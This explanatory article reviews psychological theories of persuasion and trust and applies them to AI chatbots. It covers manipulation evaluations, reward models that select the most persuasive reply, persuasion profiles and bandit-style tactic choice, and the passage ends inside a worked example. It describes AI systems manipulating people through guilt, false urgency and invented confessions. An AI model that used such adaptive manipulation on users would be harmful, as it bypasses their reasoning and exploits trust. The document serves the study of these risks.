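# Psychological theories of persuasion in AI manipulation: from fixed scripts to agents that choose their tactics

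## What manipulation is, and how a fixed script differs from an adaptive agent

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. It mostly involves large language models, which are programs that produce text in response to text, and the chatbots that companies build on them. Much of it is harmless, and people often ask for it, as when someone wants a coach to talk them into exercising. Manipulation is persuasion that works by getting around or weakening a person's ability to reason, often with a hidden aim. Social psychologists have studied for decades why people comply with requests and whom they trust, and developers can write those findings into a model's instructions or train a model to apply them.

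A leaflet gives every reader the same words, while a chatbot can drop an argument that has failed and try another. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists this real-time adjustment, along with the length of the conversations and the lack of human review, among the reasons why persuasion by generative AI carries a new kind of risk. It is plausible that an agent that changes tactics does more damage than a well-written fixed message, but several large experiments have found smaller gains than this worry would suggest.

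### Five kinds of influence

El-Sayed and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, define persuasion as any influence on belief or action that a person could in principle resist. This includes both rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (the mental shortcuts people use to decide quickly) or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses this account in a large set of experiments and also defines related terms. Deception is a special case of manipulation, in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices, and nudging changes how the choices are presented.

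A charity appeal shows the differences. A fundraiser for a children's hospital who truthfully explains what £20 buys is persuading rationally. A fundraiser who plays on a lonely donor's guilt until refusal feels impossible is manipulating, even if every statement is true. Inventing a wealthy backer who will double each gift is deception. Threatening to reveal an old embarrassment to the donor's employer is coercion, and ticking the monthly-donation box in advance is a nudge. Real appeals mix these methods. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound health evidence and also shames the client's body, and they concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice.

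The nudge is the least settled of the five. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as distinct from manipulation, but El-Sayed and colleagues had earlier listed default options, a standard nudge, among the features that contribute to AI persuasion. Philosophers have not agreed either. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), describes a surgeon who can quote a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate for the same operation. Both figures are true, and some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival rate. Noggle reports no consensus on whether a surgeon who picks that wording is manipulating the patient.

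Noggle sorts definitions of manipulation into three rough families, each of which misses clear cases. On the first view, manipulation bypasses reason, usually because the influence is hidden, but the target of nagging or a guilt trip generally knows what is going on. The second view treats manipulation as trickery that induces a faulty belief, emotion or desire. This fits Iago in *Othello* but not emotional blackmail, where the threat may be genuine. The third treats it as pressure, which covers blackmail but not pure misdirection. Noggle himself proposes that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher discussed in the entry, denies that any strict definition will work and expects no sharp lines between cases.

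Intent makes it hard to say whether a machine manipulates. Suppose a system tries many appeals, keeps whichever raises the most money, and settles on guilt without anyone having chosen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible verdicts. Perhaps manipulation never needed intent; perhaps it does, and this is something else; perhaps the system manipulates only in a looser sense; or perhaps the fault lies in carelessness about how the influence works, possibly the designer's. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining manipulative outputs by their likely effect on the reader, so nobody has to decide what the model intends.

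### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's reasoning, whatever happens next. Outcome harm is a bad result, such as a decision that leaves the person poorer or ill. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, because it fails to respect the person's capacity to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action runs against the person's interests.

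Either harm can easily occur without the other. A donor who is guilt-tripped into giving a hospital £20 has suffered the first harm, but perhaps not the second if she can spare the money and the hospital spends it well. Another donor who hears only accurate reasons and gives away her rent money is worse off, even though her reasoning was respected.

Definitions of manipulation that include a harmful outcome will therefore count different cases from those that don't. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), which introduced the Akbulut experiments to the public for Google DeepMind, described harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, so the bad outcome is part of the definition. Similarly, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal or exploitative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The first donor's guilt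 trip might not qualify under either wording.

Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong in every case. Noggle gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Some would say that the manipulation is still a wrong but that saving lives outweighs it, while others would say it isn't wrong at all.

### From a script to a learned policy

Persuasive systems differ in what information shapes the next message, and the charity appeal can take four forms.

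The simplest case is a fixed script, a message or sequence of messages that does not change with the recipient's replies. Its writer may know a lot about people in general but nothing about the particular recipient. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) used such generic appeals as one condition in two experiments on charitable giving. Participants read six social-media posts for real cancer charities, each no longer than 280 characters. People wrote some of the posts, and the language model GPT-4.5 wrote the others.

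Tailoring uses facts about the reader that the writer has before contact begins. Caffier and colleagues sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and commissioned posts to suit each group. They also included deliberate mismatches, so that an older, religious, right-leaning man might receive a post meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. This let them separate the benefit of matching the reader from the benefit of writing for any specific audience. None of these posts use information gained after contact begins, so nothing the reader does changes the appeal.

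An agent that adapts its strategy also uses the listener's replies to choose its next tactic. Suppose a donor mentions that she gave last year and never learned where the money went. An adaptive agent can drop its story about a young patient and discuss the hospital's accounts instead. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, includes a similar simulated case. When a client objected that protests block traffic and bother friends, the persuading model switched from abstract principles to the practical effects of protest.

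A policy is a rule that maps the state of a conversation to the next tactic or reply. A learned policy also draws on how other people responded in earlier conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built one for political topics from 56,283 past conversations. They trained a reward model to predict how far each possible reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) found, in experiments where models tried to persuade other models, that no psychological strategy worked best everywhere. The researchers therefore trained a model to choose among strategies, using direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse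 answers. A charity with such a policy would answer the donor's complaint using what had worked on thousands of earlier donors.

### What the model receives at each turn

The program that runs a chatbot sends the whole conversation to the language model with each new message, because the model does not retain it between replies. The model writes its next reply from that text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, calls the interface stateless. A newer option, still in beta, lets the company's servers hold the conversation, but only until five minutes after the last request. Standing instructions go in a separate field, where an operator can set a goal, a tone or a list of tactics. In most products, memory means notes saved from earlier sessions that the program adds to the text. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude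 5 generation models* (2026) points out that the user's message is only a small part of what the model receives.

The facts used for tailoring are usually in the model's instructions, the listener's replies are in the conversation history, and memory can carry either across days. A learned policy is stored in the trained parameters of the model or of a second model that ranks its drafts. Almost any chatbot adapts a little even if nobody designed it to, because its input always includes the listener's last reply. Experimenters who want a conversation without adaptation have to take steps to remove it.

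Many studies do not try to separate the four forms. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies. The AI adapted its wording to the listener but was supposed to keep the same strategy. Their reward model picked the best reply within that strategy, so even this learned policy did not fully choose its own tactics. They also compared live chat with a 200-word written message. Chats lasted nine minutes on average, so any difference between the two combines the effect of responsiveness with the effects of time and amount of argument.

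Studies also differ in what they mean by "personalisation". *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that some use it for matching a person's initial preferences and others for matching demographics, and suggests that this may explain why their findings conflict. Older studies mostly tested fixed scripts. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), most of the reviewed studies had people rate a single static message or something close to it, and only one explicitly implemented personalisation.

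### How an experiment measures persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a design that is now common. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to a persuader or to a control group, which chatted with a model about a neutral, non-political topic. Everyone then rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp), statistically adjusted for participants' initial ratings. If the control group finishes at 50 and the persuaded group at 58, the effect is 8 pp. Without the control group, researchers could not distinguish persuasion from the ordinary variation in people's answers when they rate the same statement twice. An average effect of 8 pp could mean that everyone moved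 8 points, or that one person in ten moved 80 and the rest did not move.

The meaning of a measured effect depends on the control group. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group turned over information cards that already favoured one side. Their results therefore show what an AI conversation adds to one-sided information, which is a harder test than a comparison with small talk. They also report odds ratios instead of percentage points. An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in the AI group, such as a participant crossing the midpoint of the scale, by the odds in the card group, so 1 means no difference. Because of these differences, the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

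Moving a slider to report a changed opinion takes little effort, so some studies also measure donations. Caffier and colleagues let participants divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the six charities. Hackenburg and colleagues, in 2026, offered a £1 bonus that people could give to Save the Children, so an effect of one percentage point (pp) means an average of one penny more donated per person. Asking people how persuasive a message seemed can't replace these measures. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and actual change as separate outcomes, citing experiments in which a chatbot's style changed trust and empathy without consistently changing donations. When Hackenburg's team went back to participants five to ten months later, an initial AI effect of 12.9 pp had shrunk to 1.9 pp.

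All of these measures would pick up the effects of both good reasons and dirty tricks. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure efficacy and propensity separately. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change, and the team calls it "persuasive" efficacy because honest argument may have caused some of the change. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, measured as the share of its replies that contain at least one of eight cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. A second language model does the counting, and the team checked it against human judgements. In their data, higher propensity did not reliably go with higher efficacy. The propensity measure is imperfect because some appeals to guilt are fair, and counting cues does not always separate these from manipulative ones.

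Testing adaptive manipulation involves three questions, each of which needs its own comparison. The first is whether psychological tactics have any added effect, which requires comparing an agent instructed to use them with one that has the same goal but no such instruction. The second is whether adapting has any added effect, which requires comparing an adaptive agent with one that has the same facts and the same amount of time but uses fixed tactics. The third is whether the tactics or the adaptation increase harm, either by weakening people's reasoning or by leaving them with worse decisions.

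## What psychology says about influence and trust

Some of the psychological theories that developers can draw on have held up well over decades of testing, while others have less evidence behind them than their fame suggests. The theories also bear on whether an agent gains anything by adapting, because changing tactics can help only if a tactic's effect varies between people or from one moment to the next in the same person.

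### Careful and shallow processing

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model starts from the observation that nobody can think hard about every message. It describes two routes to a changed opinion. On the central route, people work through the arguments, an effort called "elaboration", and are persuaded only if the arguments are strong. On the peripheral route, they save effort by relying on cues such as the speaker's expertise or charm. People take the central route when they are able to think about the message and motivated to do so, for example because the decision will affect them. Petty and Cacioppo also hold that opinions formed by careful thought last longer and predict behaviour better.

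Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the model on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording that argued for a new compulsory exam before graduation. The researchers told half of the students that the exam might start the next year and the rest that it was ten years away. Half heard strong arguments based on statistics, and half heard weak ones based on opinion and anecdote. The researchers attributed the arguments to either a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the expertise of the source.

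The experiment was small, with about 18 students for each of the eight combinations, and the result for expertise only just reached statistical significance. The arguments and the source were also hard to vary separately, because a good argument is itself a sign that the speaker knows the subject. Strong arguments raised students' ratings of the speaker's qualifications from 4.9 to 7.6 on an 11-point scale, whereas the prestigious commission raised them only from 5.7 to 6.8.

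Chaiken (1980) had already reported a similar pattern. People who cared about an issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, however likeable the speaker was. People who did not care responded to the speaker's likeability and ignored the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues doubted that this was conclusive, since a listener can notice that a list of arguments is long without thinking about any of them, so they put eight arguments in both of their own messages.

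*Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) found the same pattern with magazine advertisements, using sports celebrities as the cue. It became a standard reference in advertising research. *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?* (Kerr, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) repeated the study with 673 participants in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and only three of 27 findings replicated. In the British sample, ordinary citizens sold the product, a disposable razor, better than celebrities did.

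This is a poor result for the theory, but the test was flawed. Only the British participants rated the strong arguments as more persuasive than the weak ones. In Australia and the United States, 36% of participants recognised the celebrities, compared with 94% in the original study. The experiment can't show who responds to arguments and who responds to fame if participants don't find the strong arguments more persuasive and don't recognise the celebrities.

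Kerr and colleagues also cite a 1989 meta-analysis that raised the worry that only researchers associated with Petty and Cacioppo were getting the predicted results. Petty and Cacioppo had argued that earlier failed replications left out critical features. That defence is hard to assess because in their model the same feature can act as an argument, a cue or a reason to think harder, so a flexible enough reading can fit most results. A 2015 meta-analysis by Christopher Carpenter did find that argument quality matters more to people who are thinking carefully. The evidence that people rely on cues when they are not thinking carefully is weaker.

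### Cialdini's principles and step-by-step compliance

The social psychologist Robert Cialdini trained alongside salespeople and fundraisers to learn their methods, which he sorted into six principles. He added a seventh, unity, in 2016.

| Principle | Why people comply | In a charity appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | They feel obliged to return a favour, even one they never asked for | A small gift arrives before the request |
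| Scarcity | They value what seems rare or about to run out | A sponsor matches donations until a deadline |
| Authority | They follow and believe legitimate experts | A senior doctor backs the appeal |
| Commitment and consistency | They want to act in line with what they have said or done | The charity first asks for a signature of support |
| Consensus (or social proof) | They do what other people do | The appeal mentions how many neighbours have given |
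| Liking | They say yes to people they like | A friend makes the request |
| Unity | They favour people who share an identity with them | The request comes from a fellow member of a congregation |

None of these is manipulative in itself, since the doctor may be right and the deadline may be real. The principles summarize what tends to work, and each has its own experiments. Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to spend two hours taking young offenders to the zoo, and 17% agreed. They asked other students to commit to two years of weekly counselling, which the students refused, and then asked them for the zoo trip instead. This time 50% agreed. Cialdini attributes the difference to reciprocity, meaning that the listener feels obliged to make a concession because the person asking has made one. A direct replication in 2021 found the effect again.

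The evidence for consensus is more mixed. Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008) found that 44% of hotel guests reused their towels when a sign mentioned that most other guests did so, compared with 35% when the sign appealed only to protecting the environment. A German replication found no such advantage, but a later analysis combining the available studies still supported the effect.

The oldest of these classic tests concerns commitment. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) telephoned housewives in California and asked whether a team of men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list household products. Of the women with no earlier contact, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap for the same caller three days before. In a second experiment, the researchers asked residents to put up a large, ugly sign about careful driving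 on their front lawns. Only 17% agreed when this was the first request, but 76% agreed if they had earlier accepted a tiny sign about safe driving. Nearly half agreed even when the earlier favour had concerned a different cause. Freedman and Fraser suggested that saying yes once leads people to see themselves as the kind of person who helps.

Later studies of this "foot-in-the-door" technique found much smaller effects. When Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled them in 1983, the average effect was weak, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect. The technique is still especially relevant here because it is one of the few classic tactics that involve more than one step.

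### Where trust comes from

All of these tactics work better when the listener already trusts the person using them. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whose actions one cannot monitor or control. In their model, people base trust on judgements of the other party's ability (competence in the matter at hand), benevolence (goodwill towards the truster in particular) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts). Some people are also more trusting in general. When people take a risk on someone, they update these judgements based on the result, so trust grows or shrinks with experience.

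The 1995 paper proposed this model without testing it. Jason Colquitt, Brent Scott and Jeffery LePine (2007) then combined 132 samples and found that ability, benevolence and integrity each contributed separately to trust. Most of this evidence comes from workplace surveys in which people report both their trust in a colleague or manager and their opinion of that person, so it supports the three-part division better than it supports claims about cause. The division is still useful for thinking about machines, because a person can believe that a chatbot is highly competent without believing that it wishes them well.

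Daniel McAllister (1995) drew a related distinction between trust based on judgement (this person is reliable and knows the job) and trust based on feeling (we care about each other). He surveyed 194 managers and professionals about colleagues in other parts of their organisations. Trust from feeling generally went with some degree of trust from judgement, perhaps because people need evidence of reliability before they invest emotionally. Trust from feeling also went with making an effort to notice and meet the colleague's needs. McAllister surveyed people at one stage of existing relationships, so his data can't show how quickly a stranger could build either kind of trust, or whether a persuader could build trust from feeling without first building trust from judgement.

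Reciprocal self-disclosure is the best-studied way to build closeness quickly. When one person reveals something personal, the other tends to reveal something of similar depth, and both come to like each other more. Arthur Aron and colleagues (1997) had pairs of strangers take turns answering questions for 45 minutes. Some pairs got increasingly intimate questions, and others got small-talk questions. Afterwards the first group rated their closeness at about 4.1 on a seven-point scale, against 3.3 for the second. Nancy Collins and Lynn Miller's 1994 meta-analysis found that people like those who confide in them and also like people they have confided in. Susan Sprecher and colleagues (2013) found that strangers liked each other more if they took turns disclosing than if one talked at length while the other listened. A chatbot can easily take turns, but it has no personal life, so any personal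 confession it offers in return is invented.

People are also poor at noticing when something is made up. Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014) holds that people assume honesty unless something prompts them to doubt it, such as an obvious motive to lie or a contradiction with known facts. Levine considers this habit sensible because most people are honest most of the time. In a survey of 1,000 Americans that he ran with Kim Serota and Franklin Boster, about 60% reported telling no lies in the previous day, and about 5% told roughly half of the lies reported.

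The classic evidence is Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis of more than 24,000 people judging whether others were lying. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, which is what a bias towards belief would produce. Accuracy therefore depends on how often the speaker lies. If nine statements in ten are true, these rates give an overall accuracy of about 60% (0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 47). If nine in ten are false, accuracy falls to about 48%. A bias towards belief helps people judge mostly honest speakers but makes them less accurate with a source that lies routinely.

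The bias is well established, but its cause is more contested. Chris Street, for example, argues that people make an informed guess from what they know about the situation rather than starting from a default. In his account, they believe others because that guess is usually right. If people learned that a certain kind of chatbot often deceives, Street would expect them to trust such chatbots less from the start, whereas Levine would expect many to go on believing each message until something in it made them suspicious.

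### How people resist

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994) holds that people learn over a lifetime how persuaders operate and what they want. Once a customer recognises a compliment as a sales technique, they interpret it differently and may think worse of the person who gave it. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani (2000) tested this with shop assistants who flattered their customers. People who only watched the exchange were often more suspicious than the customers, because the customers were busy taking part in the conversation. When the assistant's motive was obvious, the customers noticed it too. This result suggests that an interactive persuader has an advantage over a poster, since keeping up a conversation takes some of the attention a person would need to recognise the persuasion.

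People can recognise a tactic and still be influenced by it. *Sensed but Not Told* summarises earlier work in which disclosure changed people's opinion of AI-generated content more readily than what they chose or shared.

Forewarning gives people the same knowledge before the attempt begins. In an experiment by Jonathan Freedman and David Sears (1965), teenagers who learned ten minutes in advance that a speaker would argue against letting teenagers drive were harder to persuade than those who had no notice, because they had time to prepare counterarguments. Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn's 2003 meta-analysis confirmed that warnings generally increase resistance once people hear the message. It also found that some people shift towards the persuader's position between the warning and the message, apparently to avoid looking gullible if they give way later.

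In William McGuire's inoculation theory, people practise resisting persuasion by meeting a weakened version of an attack along with a refutation of it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis (1961) tested this on beliefs that people had never heard anyone dispute, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. On a 15-point scale, belief was about 12.6 without an attack and 6.6 after one. Reading arguments in favour of the belief beforehand helped little (7.4 after the attack), while reading weak objections and their refutations helped much more (10.3).

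John Banas and Stephen Rains (2010) pooled 54 later tests of inoculation and found a moderate benefit over no treatment (d = 0.43, a little under half a standard deviation) and a smaller one over purely supportive messages (d = 0.22). They did not find support for some of the theory's finer predictions, including that a stronger sense of threat produces stronger resistance. So inoculation works, though perhaps not for the reasons McGuire gave. Part of its appeal is that people can learn to recognise a technique instead of a particular claim. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to chatbots in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They labelled manipulative tactics as they appeared, which cut the shift in users' beliefs by 78%.

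### What the theories predict about adaptation

These theories imply both advantages and problems for a persuader that adapts its tactics. According to the elaboration likelihood model, the best tactic depends on how hard the listener is thinking, which can change during a conversation, as when a donor who was only chatting starts to ask about the charity's accounts. Research on trust also suggests that the best tactic depends on the listener, because someone who doubts a speaker's competence needs different reassurance from someone who doubts the speaker's motives.

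An agent that appeals to sympathy, then urgency, then expert opinion gives the listener three chances to recognise a sales effort. The persuasion knowledge model implies that this should reduce the listener's goodwill towards the agent. Truth-default theory implies that the risk to the agent is greatest if a new appeal contradicts an earlier one.

Adapting persuasive tactics to individuals can help more when people differ more in how they respond to them. Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion*, measured these differences for three of Cialdini's principles. They asked 179 students to rate science-fiction novels, some of which came with a line suggesting that experts recommended the book (authority), that many people had bought it (consensus) or that it was hard to get (scarcity). Authority and consensus raised ratings on average, while scarcity had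 no reliable effect, but responses varied widely between students. The estimated effect of consensus was negative for 41% of them. That figure overstates the problem, because each student saw only two messages per principle and the individual estimates were noisy. The negative effect was statistically significant for 13% of students.

Kaptein and Eckles ran a second experiment with 70 students over three weekly sessions to check whether these were lasting traits or passing moods. The differences persisted, and personality questionnaires explained only a small part of them. The experiment shows that people reliably respond better to some principles than to others. But because it included no messages without a tactic, we can't conclude from it that a particular principle works worse on someone than no tactic.

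### Persuasion profiles

A persuasion profile records how strongly one person responds to each principle. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) describes building one from either questionnaires or the person's past behaviour. *Adaptive persuasive systems* took the questionnaire approach, developing a scale of susceptibility to each principle with 215 people. It then used scores on the scale to choose text messages for a two-week trial meant to reduce snacking.

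Learning from behaviour is closer to what an adaptive agent does, and Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, explain the arithmetic. Suppose that reminders citing experts work on 70% of users in general, but have worked on only three of ten occasions with one particular user. Ten occasions are too few to trust on their own, so the system blends the two figures:

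estimated success rate = (k + M × μ) / (n + M)

Here *n* is the number of attempts with this user, *k* is the number that worked, μ is the success rate in the population, and *M* is the weight given to the population rate, measured in imaginary extra attempts. If 3 of 10 attempts worked, μ is 70%, and *M* is 10, the estimate is (3 + 7) / (10 + 10), or 50%. As attempts accumulate, the user's own record dominates the estimate.

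The system then draws a random value for each principle from the range of success rates that are still plausible for it, and sends a message based on the principle with the highest draw. If it always used the principle with the highest estimated success rate, it might settle too early on one that had succeeded by chance. Principles with little data have a wide range, so the system still tries them occasionally.

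Kaptein and van Halteren tried this on 1,129 users of a commercial fitness service. Users wore an activity monitor and uploaded its data by connecting it to a computer. The service emailed those who had stopped uploading. The researchers randomly divided users into four groups. One received a plain reminder. Another always received an appeal to authority, which people had rated the most motivating in a pretest. A third received a random mixture of messages, and the fourth received messages chosen according to each user's profile. A reminder counted as successful if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it.

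The plain reminder had the highest raw success rate, at 28.5%, followed by the profile-based messages (26.3%), the random mixture (25.6%) and the authority message (24.2%), with no statistically reliable difference between the groups overall. The evidence for adaptation is that, although all the reminders became less effective with repetition, the profile-based ones did so most slowly. Their decline was significantly slower than that of the plain reminder and the authority message, but not that of the random mixture (p = 0.13). Fewer users abandoned the service in the profile-based group (18.9%) than in the random group (20.8%) or the plain group (25.1%), but these differences could also be due to chance.

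The trial therefore gives only weak support for adaptation. Much of the benefit may come from variety, which a script could also provide by rotating its messages. The pretest was also a poor guide, since the authority message, which had done best in it, did worst in practice.

### Matching messages to motives

Other researchers have studied a broader kind of fit, between a message's content and what a person cares about. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 702 experiments with about 206,000 participants. A typical experiment might encourage volunteering by stressing new contacts to people who want relationships and stressing social benefits to people with altruistic goals.

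Matched messages did better than comparison messages by an average of r = 0.20, where r is a correlation that would be 0 if matching made no difference. An effect of this size roughly doubles the odds of success, so if 30 people in 100 would agree after the comparison message, about 47 would agree after the matched one. Earlier meta-analyses of matching by demographics or health beliefs had mostly found r below 0.10, which suggests that knowing a person's goals helps a persuader more than knowing their age or gender.

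Effects vary widely around the average. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues calculated the range where a new experiment's result would probably fall. For most outcomes, it ran from −0.20 or lower to above 0.50. They expect about one matching effect in ten to be −0.20 or lower, meaning the matched message does clearly worse than its alternative. They found little sign of publication bias overall, although one group of results clustered suspiciously close to the threshold for significance.

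Several findings suggest that the effect would be smaller for a persuader who has just met the listener. The largest effects came from experiments that created the relevant motive in the laboratory, for instance with a preparatory task (r = 0.22). Effects were smaller when researchers measured a motive people already had (r = 0.17) and smallest when they guessed it from a proxy such as nationality (r = 0.14), though the last two did not differ reliably. An agent talking to a stranger usually has to measure or guess the listener's motive. Nearly two-thirds of the experiments used students, and the average effect was below 0.10 among patients and people at risk of illness.

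### When a mismatch backfires

A matched message may beat a mismatched one because the match helps or because the mismatch hurts. The 2022 review offers tentative evidence that both happen. Matched messages had an advantage of 0.30 over messages that conflicted with people's motives, but only 0.19 over messages that were irrelevant to them and 0.17 over generic ones.

*Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) separated the two effects in a pair of experiments. In the first, 689 American adults imagined an invitation to volunteer at a recycling centre. Every version of the invitation mentioned a drawback. The neutral version gave a general one, such as most days being less pleasant than the tour. In the others, the drawback threatened one of six common reasons for volunteering, such as social approval or the chance to learn. Willingness to volunteer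 averaged 4.9 out of 7 after the neutral version, 4.0 when the drawback threatened a motive less important to the participant, and 3.5 when it threatened a major one.

In the second experiment, which used political values, 1,101 Americans saw an advertisement for a fictional group that worked to reduce crime, written in liberal, conservative or neutral terms. For a moderate liberal, the study's model predicted that the liberal version would improve attitudes by 0.07 standard deviations compared with the neutral one, while the conservative version would worsen them by 1.05. Matched messages had a reliable advantage only among people with strong political views, and for most of the political range the neutral advertisement did at least as well as the matched one. Mismatched messages also made people more willing to act against the group, for example by discouraging a friend from volunteering.

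A mismatched message backfires when it conflicts with a motive the listener cares about, and the harm grows with the importance of that motive. A message that is merely irrelevant to the listener's interests tends to do little damage. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues designed their materials to provoke conflict in a polarised country, and they expect weaker effects where both sides share the values in question. Liberals and conservatives both care about fairness, for example, so an appeal to fairness is unlikely to offend either.

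Tone can cause a similar reaction. People value their freedom to choose, and a message that seems to threaten it produces reactance, a mixture of irritation and an urge to do the opposite. Petrova (2026) describes a research synthesis in the *Journal of Communication* which found that forceful language in health campaigns sets off this response and makes persuasion less likely. An agent that raises the pressure after each refusal would run into the same problem.

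If knowing a listener helps mainly by avoiding offence, a careful neutral script gets much of the same benefit without knowing anything about them. This may partly explain why large experiments with AI have found only small benefits from adaptation. An adaptive agent also has more chances to guess wrong, although it can see the listener's reaction and back off.

### What the theories leave out

Most of these experiments tested one message, or a short sequence fixed in advance, from a source who was, or appeared to be, human. The Missouri students, for example, could not answer the voice in their headphones. In the 2022 review, matching worked better for short messages than for long ones, and better for messages people saw once than for those they saw repeatedly, so it would be risky to assume that the effect grows over an hour of conversation. The trust research has a different limitation.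 McAllister's managers had real working relationships, but he questioned them at only one point in time and did not watch trust develop.

The theories also describe tactics without establishing which one to use next. Freedman and Fraser increased compliance by starting with a small request, and Cialdini increased it by starting with an enormous one. A 2005 meta-analysis by Alexandre Pascual and Nicolas Guéguen found the two techniques about equally effective. Neither explanation includes a rule for deciding which to try on a particular person, or for responding when that person hesitates. Researchers also don't agree on a list of tactics. Kaptein and van Halteren note that other classifications contain 40, 64, or more than 100, and that using several at once does not necessarily work better than using one.

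Persuasion profiles include a rule for choosing tactics, but the rule treats each attempt as a separate event. How often appeals to authority have worked on a user does not indicate whether an expert's opinion would still work after a friendly appeal has failed, or after the user has complained about being pestered. The fitness service also had unusually clear feedback, since a user either uploaded data within a day or did not. In a conversation, the only feedback may be a sentence such as "I'll think about it", which could mean interest, politeness or irritation. An agent that chooses its tactics has to interpret that sentence and decide what to do next, and the classic experiments provide almost no data on how to do this.

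## Why an adaptive agent could do more harm than a script

The usual reason for expecting adaptive agents to be more dangerous than scripts is that people differ, so an agent that picks the right appeal for each person should succeed more often than any single message. This holds only if the best tactic varies from person to person and the agent can tell what kind of person it is dealing with.

### The value of adapting

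Suppose that a persuader can choose among several tactics, and let μ(a,x) be the chance that tactic *a* works on listener *x*. The value of adapting is then

V = E_x[max_a μ(a,x)] − max_a E_x[μ(a,x)]

E_x is the average over all listeners. The first term is the success rate of a persuader who uses the best tactic for each listener. The second is the success rate of a persuader who uses the same tactic on everyone, choosing the one that works best on average. V is the first term minus the second. It is never negative, because the first persuader can use the same tactic on everyone. It is zero whenever one tactic is best for every listener, even if some listeners are much easier to persuade than others.

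Computer scientists call this kind of choice a contextual bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the standard version. In each round, an algorithm takes in some information about a user, called the context, then picks one action and receives a reward. It gets no information about what reward the other actions would have brought. Websites use such algorithms to choose which news stories or advertisements to show. The fitness service that drew random values to choose its reminder emails also used a bandit method.

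Persuasion is harder for a chatbot than in the textbook case, because the chatbot has to infer the context from what the person writes.

### A worked example

A hypothetical hospital charity has two equally common kinds of donor. Tactic A is a story about a young patient, tactic B is an endorsement from a senior doctor, and tactic C is a plain account of what the money buys. The chances of success are invented.

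| Tactic | First kind | Second kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: patient's story | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| B: doctor's endorsement | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| C: plain facts | 28% | 28% | 28% |

Suppose first that the charity has only A and B. Any fixed choice succeeds with 20% of donors, and perfect matching succeeds with 30%, so V is 10 points. An agent that guesses the donor's kind correctly with probability *q* succeeds 30% of the time when it is right and 10% when it is wrong, so its overall success rate is 10 + 20*q* per cent. Guessing at random (*q* = 0.5) gives 20%, the same as a fixed choice, and guessing correctly three times in four gives 25%.

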